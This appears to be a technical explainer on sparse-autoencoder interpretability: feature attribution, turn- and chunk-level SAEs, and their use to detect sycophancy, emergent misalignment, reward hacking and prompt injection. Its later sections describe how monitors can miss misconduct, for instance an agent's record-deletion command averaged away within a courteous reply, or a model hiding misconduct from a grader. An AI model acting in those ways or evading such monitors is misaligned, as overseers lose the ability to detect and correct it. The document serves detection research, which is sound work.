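Investigators often look at the features that become more active with a behaviour. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found a case where this would have been a mistake. They studied sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because others disagree. Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice questions after reading three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer. By their main measure, it switched to that answer on about 76% of 400 questions that it could otherwise answer confidently.

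They used an SAE at layer 19 to compare activations with and without this pressure, and sorted the features that changed most into four families:

- Baseline-reasoning features fire on ordinary humanities questions and became less active under pressure.
- Consensus-signal features became more active on statements such as "all three models agree".
- Named-attribution features became more active when a user's message quoted named models.
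- Channel-framing features respond to whether the arguments arrive as the model's own earlier messages or as results from a tool.

The consensus features look like the obvious explanation. To test this, Kumarappan and Mujoo held up to 100 features at their normal averages on 50 of the questions:

| Features held at normal levels | Change in probability of the wrong answer | Change in probability of the correct answer |
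|---|---|---|
| Only those that rose | −2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Only those that fell | −15.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Both kinds | −21.9 points | +3.5 points |

These changes are relative to a run in which the activations passed through the SAE with no other modification. That step alone lowered the probability of the wrong answer by 9.4 points, so comparing against the unmodified model would have exaggerated every effect.

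Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the falling features account for essentially all of the causal effect, and that pressure suppresses normal reasoning more than it activates a mechanism for sycophancy. The separate results support this, but the combined effect is about 4 points larger than the sum of the separate effects. The rising features may therefore matter more when the falling ones are back at their normal levels.

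The choice of layer also matters. In other experiments, Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the change of answer to layers 14 to 18. A consensus signal could have changed the answer in those layers and been only faintly present at layer 19, where restoring it to normal would come too late. They found similar differences between features in SAEs for layers 15, 16 and 18, but report the results of holding features at normal levels only for layer 19.

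The family names should also be read with some caution. Between four and eight of the 31 labelled features respond partly to the letter of the correct answer or to the subject matter. When the researchers tested the labels with short prompts they had written, seven of nine baseline-reasoning features responded as expected, but only one of four consensus features and one of five named-attribution features did. Restoring the "reasoning" features also did little to restore correct reasoning, since most of the probability taken from the wrong answer went to the other wrong answers.

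Features whose activation falls after fine-tuning also matter in emergent misalignment. OpenAI reports that features for a helpful assistant suppress emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, adding back a feature for the assistant's claims about its role reduced misalignment in a fine-tuned Llama model from 22.9% to 1.7%.

The attribution difference can identify such features without a separate search. Suppose a feature makes the bad completion less likely, with a gradient of +0.4, and its component has fallen from an average of 2.0 to 0.5. Its attribution is $-(0.4)(0.5 - 2.0) = +0.6$. The positive score means the drop made the bad completion more likely.

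### The approximation, the cost and the examples

The linear approximation works well for small changes. In tests on four language models by Guo and colleagues, the gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe was right in 17% to 35%, partly because it read only the last token and often predicted no change. When the researchers steered at a feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the estimate was wrong by more than half for most features. A feature's attribution therefore does not reliably predict the effect of very strong steering, such as the tenfold setting in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration.

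The approximation can also fail for an ordinary ablation if the gradient changes between the feature's current value and its average. For example, if a later part of the network is already fully switched on, a small reduction in the feature has no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the feature completely might still switch that part off. Integrated gradients reduce this error by combining gradients from several points between the two values, but this takes more computation.

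Even exact ablation misses some causes. If either of two features is enough to produce the behaviour, removing just one has no effect, so both look unimportant. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training a model with its 20 causal features blocked, and misalignment gradually returned. They then found other features in the same layer that could also steer it. Their evidence suggests that the model had come to produce misalignment in another way, so a list of causal features can be accurate but incomplete.

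Steering can confirm a ranking, but steering every feature to produce one would take too much compute. Ustaomeroglu and Qu began with the 500 features whose activity had changed most, steered with each at a fixed strength, and kept about 80 for tests at 15 strengths. They steered both the original and the misaligned model on 44 prompts. With one answer per prompt, the first round takes 44,000 answers and the second about 106,000. Testing all of the roughly 131,000 features at every strength would take about 173 million. Starting with the features that changed most excludes causal features whose activity hardly changes, a weakness that attribution is meant to avoid.

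Attribution requires the investigator to already have examples of the behaviour. The model must also behave well some of the time on the same prompts, and a grader must be able to tell the good answers from the bad ones. If the behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000, collecting 35 bad examples takes about 35,000 samples. If the model hides its misconduct well enough that the grader marks bad answers as good, both the pairs of good and bad answers and the feature ranking will be wrong.

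## Training on longer stretches of text

Better filters and rankings cannot recover a feature that the SAE never learned, or one that its sparse code always leaves out. Researchers then have to train a different SAE. Several groups have done so by changing how much text each code describes, so that a signal present throughout a passage no longer has to compete with the current word at every token.

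This could also leave investigators with fewer feature activations to review. Der and colleagues note in Anthropic's June 2026 research update that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of them.

### Averaging the three components

In the earlier example, each token's activation had components of size 6 for the token's identity, 4 for grammar and 1 for a propensity. The SAE had room for only two features, so it left out the propensity at every token. Now suppose the researcher averages the activations over 100 tokens and trains the SAE on the average.

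Let a component of size $s$ vary around zero from token to token, and let its values at two different tokens have a correlation of $\rho$. The expected squared size of its average over $n$ tokens is

$$s^2\,\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

If the values are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and averaging over 100 tokens divides the squared size by 100. The propensity has the same value at every token, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

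| Component | Squared size at one token | Average of 100 tokens, $\rho = 0$ for the first two | Average of 100 tokens, $\rho = 0.05$ for the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token identity | 36 | 0.36 | 2.14 |
| Grammar | 16 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Propensity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the independent case the order reverses, and even an SAE with room for only one feature would learn the propensity. Der and colleagues express the same idea by describing averaging as a low-pass filter, which keeps what changes slowly along the text and removes what changes from one token to the next.

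A small correlation is enough to undo this, as the last column shows. At $\rho = 0.018$ token identity ties with the propensity, and at 0.05 it ranks first again. A longer passage would not help much, because the squared size of the average never falls below $s^2\rho$, which is 1.8 here. Real passages do have such correlations. A page of French, a Python file and a bulleted list each have similar surface content throughout. Surface content common to all texts matters less, because the SAE's offset can reconstruct it. Averaging therefore removes the form of individual words more reliably than the form of the text as a whole.

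The passage also has to be long enough. At 32 tokens, token identity still has a squared size of 1.1, slightly more than the propensity's. And the propensity has to be present on most of the passage. If it appears on only half of the 100 tokens, its average is 0.5 and its squared size is 0.25, which is again smaller than token identity's.

### Codes for whole turns and passages

The simplest design keeps the SAE as it is and changes only its input. In work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, published in June 2026, Der and colleagues averaged the activations over one turn $T$ of a conversation, meaning a single message from the user or the assistant. They trained an SAE to rebuild that average:

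$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{y}(\bar{x}) - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

The SAE used activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had 32,768 features, with a budget of 128 active features. A 200-token assistant reply therefore has about 128 active features, while a per-token SAE with the same budget would produce about 25,600 separate activations.

Because the average contains no detail about individual tokens, Der and colleagues also built a nested SAE that handles both levels. The whole dictionary rebuilds each token, and the first $h$ features must also rebuild the turn's average on their own:

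$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \lVert \hat{y}(x_t) - x_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \hat{y}_{1:h}(\bar{x}) - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

In the main version, $h$ is half the dictionary and $\alpha$ is 1.

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied averaging to ordinary text in *Beyond Token Scale*. They cut documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE rebuilds a chunk's average activation, just as the turn-averaged SAE does for a message. The Cross-Chunk SAE receives the average of one chunk, $\mu_A$, and has to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk, $\mu_B$, and the other way round:

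$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - s\,\mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - s\,\mu_A \rVert^2\Big)$$

The language model reads the two chunks separately, so neither set of activations contains information copied from the other chunk. In the three-component example, if the words are independent, any token identity left in $\mu_A$ is unrelated to $\mu_B$, so encoding it does not lower the loss, but encoding a propensity that runs through both chunks does. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines the two objectives and uses only the first half of the dictionary to predict the neighbouring chunk.

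All of these SAEs were trained on the same billion tokens. The chunks have a mean length of about 200 tokens, so the chunk-level SAEs had only about five million chunk averages to learn from.

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a single step of a worked solution as the unit. They train a decoder to rebuild the step's text from a sparse code and the preceding steps, so the code only needs to hold the information that the step adds.

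### Linking the codes of neighbouring tokens

Two other designs still produce a code for each token. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the assumption that meaning changes slowly along a text while syntax changes quickly. They set aside 20% of the features as "high-level" and add a term to the loss that rewards these features for being similar at neighbouring tokens:

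$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{high}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{all}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

The first term makes the high-level features reconstruct the token as well as they can alone, and the second lets the remaining 80% fill in the rest. For a batch of $N$ texts, let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $\operatorname{sim}$ be cosine similarity. Half of the contrastive term is

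$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp \operatorname{sim}\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp \operatorname{sim}\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and the other half is the same with the roles of the two tokens exchanged.

Without the comparison with other texts, the SAE could satisfy the term by giving every token the same high-level code. With two texts in the batch, the loss for this half is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) if all the codes are identical, and $\ln(1 + 1/e)$ (about 0.31) if codes match within each text and have nothing in common between texts. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a plain penalty on change from token to token, the features became worse at identifying the subject of a text and the exam question a token came from.

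A feature's timescale need not be a choice made in advance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE that learns one for each feature. The encoder produces a sparse activation $a_j$ at each token as usual, but the decoder reads a running state:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Training adjusts $\lambda_j$ along with the other weights. Without new activation, the state halves in about 7 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$, 69 when $\lambda_j = 0.99$, and 693 at the maximum of 0.999.

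This method addresses the competition for places because the budget limits $a$ and not $h$. In the version of the example with pooled budgets, the propensity had a place on one token in four. If its feature has $\lambda_j = 0.99$ and an activation of 4 on those tokens, its state stays close to 1 on every token. In the trained SAEs, the budget was 20 features per token, but the state had about 400 to 500 nonzero features. The method adds about 16,000 parameters. The alternative from Lubana and colleagues, which predicts part of each activation from the context, needs an attention module with about a billion parameters at the same dictionary size.

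### Whether the features are more abstract

The clearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' test, which counts high-level features. Mean-Chunk scored 34.8%, against 17.2% for the standard token-level SAE. With 1,000 features sampled from each dictionary, this difference is far too large to be due to chance. Joint-Chunk SAEs with three other weightings scored between 29.5% and 34.4%, so the result does not depend on a single setting.

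About two thirds of the Mean-Chunk features still failed. The test may also favour chunk-level features, because the judge reads passages without activation values and could overlook an abstract token-level feature that fires at a single point, such as where a program divides by zero.

The Temporal SAE, which still has to reconstruct each token, gained nothing on this test. Evidence is also mixed on how well the method separates slow features from fast ones. Bhalla and colleagues found that the high-level group changed more smoothly than the rest in Pythia-160M. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports the opposite for a separately trained Temporal SAE on the same model, using the same measure. Both papers report that the high-level group was smoother in Gemma 2 2B.

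The test on reasoning bears more directly on wording features. Wang and colleagues had a language model write passages showing five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, where someone revises an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle. For each SAE, they chose one feature per kind of reasoning and set a cutoff that at most 5% of unrelated documents exceeded. They tested these features on passages rewritten to keep the same reasoning but remove words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages. The backtracking features from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%, about the same rate as in unrelated text.

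This is to be expected, given Ma and colleagues' finding that many supposed reasoning features respond to inserted words. But the comparison disadvantages the token-level SAEs more than it appears to, because the rewriting instructions removed the words on which those SAEs' features had been observed to fire. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that real examples of reasoning often lack such words. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the best average recall across the five kinds of reasoning. An investigator would therefore gain most from a chunk-level SAE when the model's wording is unfamiliar.

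Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that share few words. It ranked the right passage among the top five of 749 candidates in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

In Der and colleagues' best-known example, an assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and wrongly answered 95. The turn-averaged SAE had active features for "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and for confidently stating incorrect numerical facts. The nested SAE also had a feature for incorrect answers to puzzles. The per-token SAE's features were for digits, place values and arithmetic, and none indicated that the answer was wrong.

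The example is striking, but Der and colleagues chose it by browsing held-out conversations for clear contrasts. It is also unclear what the first feature responds to, because the other texts they print for it are wrong answers to the same sort of puzzle. If chatbots usually get these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzle itself would have the same top examples, and the labelling model could reasonably describe them all as incorrect answers. Running the SAE on the correct answer, 88, would help settle this. The second feature is more convincing because its examples include a different kind of mistake, a claim that 119 is the largest prime below 100.

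In a broader comparison on 2,000 turns, a language model judge compared two lists of feature labels with a structured summary of each turn and chose the list that described the turn more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list over the best-performing per-token list in 79.7% of cases, but this result depended on how the researchers prompted the judge. In a separate check of four prompting set-ups, the judge chose the turn-averaged list in between 68% and 84% of cases under three of them, and in about 50%, which is chance, under the fourth.

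When the judge instead had to use only the labels to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with per-token features. Distinctive words identify a text very well, so an investigator looking for the one transcript in which an agent used a particular password would do better with the per-token SAE.

### What the average leaves out

Averaging discards most of what distinguishes one token from another. Der and colleagues measured reconstruction error as a share of the activations' squared length, so that a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1:

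| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE has a higher error than reconstructing nothing, which would give an error of 1. The information lost by averaging explains only part of this error, since using the turn's true average as the guess for every token would give an error below 1. The rest arises because the SAE never saw single tokens in training. Researchers therefore cannot use it to study what happens at a particular word.

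The nested SAE nearly matched the specialist on each task, but it did much worse than either specialist at describing whole turns, winning at most 31.5% of its comparisons. Only half of its dictionary is available for turn-level features. Der and colleagues found that these features made up about 99% of the 128 strongest on a typical turn, so the nested SAE behaved much like a smaller turn-averaged SAE.

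For a safety investigation, the more serious risk is that averaging hides a brief, decisive moment. Suppose an agent writes 600 tokens of courteous explanation and code, 15 of which are a command that deletes the customer records. The command produces a component of size 6 on those 15 tokens, and the courteous tone has size 1 throughout. Averaged over the turn, the command's component has size 0.15 and squared size of about 0.02, while the tone's is still 1. The SAE's active features would probably match a polite, technical reply and miss the deletion.

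Shorter passages reduce this risk. If a 32-token chunk contains the whole command, the component's average is 2.8 and its squared size is 7.9, so it would easily be included. In their reasoning test, Wang and colleagues scored each document by its highest-scoring chunk, which would allow a brief action like this to affect the document's score. But shorter chunks also average away less of the surface detail, as the 32-token calculation showed, so no single length suits both a brief action and a weak, steady propensity.

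Language models may also concentrate information at particular tokens. Der and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the activation at a full stop can contain a summary of the sentence before it, and that the last token of a name holds much of the model's information about the person or thing named. An average gives these tokens the same weight as any other. In steering experiments by Ye and colleagues, directions from the last token of the prompt worked more than twice as often as directions averaged over answers, which suggests that averaging lost information there too.

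Using a single code for a whole response also loses information about timing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses SAE features to detect reward hacking, in which a model games its training objective, and tracks the signal token by token to see when it emerges in the model's written reasoning. A single code could show that the signal was present, but not whether it came before or after the model stated its plan.

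### Topics and tones also persist

A feature that stays active over a long passage does not necessarily represent a propensity, because many other things also persist that long. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, the slowest features tracked the subject of the text. The researchers joined exam questions from different subjects and used a linear probe to identify the current subject at each token. A probe on features chosen only for their high $\lambda_j$ did nearly as well as one on features chosen using subject labels.

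Predicting a neighbouring passage has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network with no sparsity limit to predict one chunk's average from the other's, and it explained about 68% of the variance. Two passages from one document share their subject, language, layout and author's style, all of which help the prediction. A propensity would also help, but possibly only a little.

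Propensities of the language model itself pose a further difficulty. If a propensity is equally present in everything the model reads or writes, the SAE's offset would absorb it, as in the single-token case. The propensity has to vary between passages in the training data for the SAE to learn a feature for it.

The training text makes this unlikely for many propensities, because other people or other models wrote it. Der and colleagues trained on a collection of chatbot conversations from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. Their feature for wrong answers therefore shows that Qwen2.5 represents errors in replies it reads, but the feature may not be active when Qwen2.5 makes its own errors. Similarly, the backtracking passages describe somebody changing a plan, but the model is not changing a plan of its own when it reads them. Training on transcripts of the model's own behaviour, with good and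 bad conduct in similar tasks, would make the SAE more likely to learn the distinction.

Slow features also cause problems for label-based filters. They become active more often than fast features at punctuation and conjunctions, perhaps because the model gathers information about the preceding text there. On Gemma 2 2B, the labels for slow features scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for fast ones. A labelling model given only the tokens where a slow feature fires could describe it as a comma feature, and an investigator might then discard it even though its state tracks the subject of the whole document.

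### Tests on safety-relevant behaviour

None of the experiments on these designs tested whether a feature tracks a model's own propensity for misconduct across different wordings. Wang and colleagues tested retrieval, reasoning, classification and steering, but no safety-relevant behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested whether their features predict properties such as the length and correctness of a mathematical step. The other three groups did include safety-related material.

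Bhalla and colleagues applied a Temporal SAE to Anthropic's dataset for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. It contains pairs of replies, one chosen by a human rater and one rejected. Features for crime, violence and physical intimacy were more active in the rejected replies. So were features for formal language, quotations and transition words, which seemed irrelevant until the researchers noticed that rejected replies were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38. Raters had often preferred a short, unhelpful reply to a long, harmful one. Features for form again led to a useful discovery about the data, but it provides little evidence about what any model tends to do.

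Der and colleagues looked for features related to the traits of evil, hallucination and sycophancy. They gave Qwen2.5 system prompts that either encouraged or discouraged a trait, kept the replies where a grader agreed that the prompt had worked, and ranked features by the ratio of their average activity in the two groups of replies. Both the turn-averaged and the per-token SAE produced relevant features, including several for "jailbroken" characters that offer harmful help. Der and colleagues did not measure which SAE's list was better.

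For sycophancy, the per-token list includes exclamation marks and the phrase "Keep up the good work". The turn-averaged list has fewer features of this sort, but its top entries are friendly farewells, workplace praise and motivational pep talks, which describe how a flattering reply sounds. A model could also be sycophantic by giving up a correct answer under pressure, in a reply with none of these qualities. For hallucination, the top turn-averaged feature was about an assistant declining to predict uncertain events, which seems close to the opposite of the trait.

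They also traced the influence of features through a 14-turn conversation in which a chatbot first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. In the graph from the turn-averaged SAE, a feature for jailbreak prompts contributed strongly to the nonsense, and features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns contributed to the jailbreak feature. The per-token SAE had no feature for jailbreaks, and its graph led back to chemical names and a data format. The turn-averaged graph is much easier to follow, but the researchers assembled it by hand for one conversation and did not test whether removing the jailbreak feature would stop the nonsense.

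*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports the most systematic of the safety-related tests. The test concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent reads. The researchers took records of an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B working on banking, travel and office tasks. They used only failed attacks, because a successful one would leave an obvious trace such as an unauthorised payment. They ran each record through Gemma 2 2B, which served as a monitor, and trained a probe to detect the injection at the last token of the untrusted text. They then applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later.

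Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the injection, but their accuracy fell towards chance at later tokens. The signal lasted longer in slow features, and steering with them had the largest and most consistent effect on whether the monitor reported an injection. This longer-lasting signal would help a monitor that checks an agent only when it is about to act, while a monitor that reads every token as it arrives could rely on fast features.

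The signal reflects text the monitor has read, and may not reflect whether the agent is inclined to obey the injection. The injections also came from only two types of attack, so the probe may have learned their stock phrasing, which the slow features would also preserve. Repeating the test with reworded injections would show how much of the signal depends on that phrasing. Measuring the features in the agent's own activations, and including successful attacks, could show whether the features also predict when the agent will obey.
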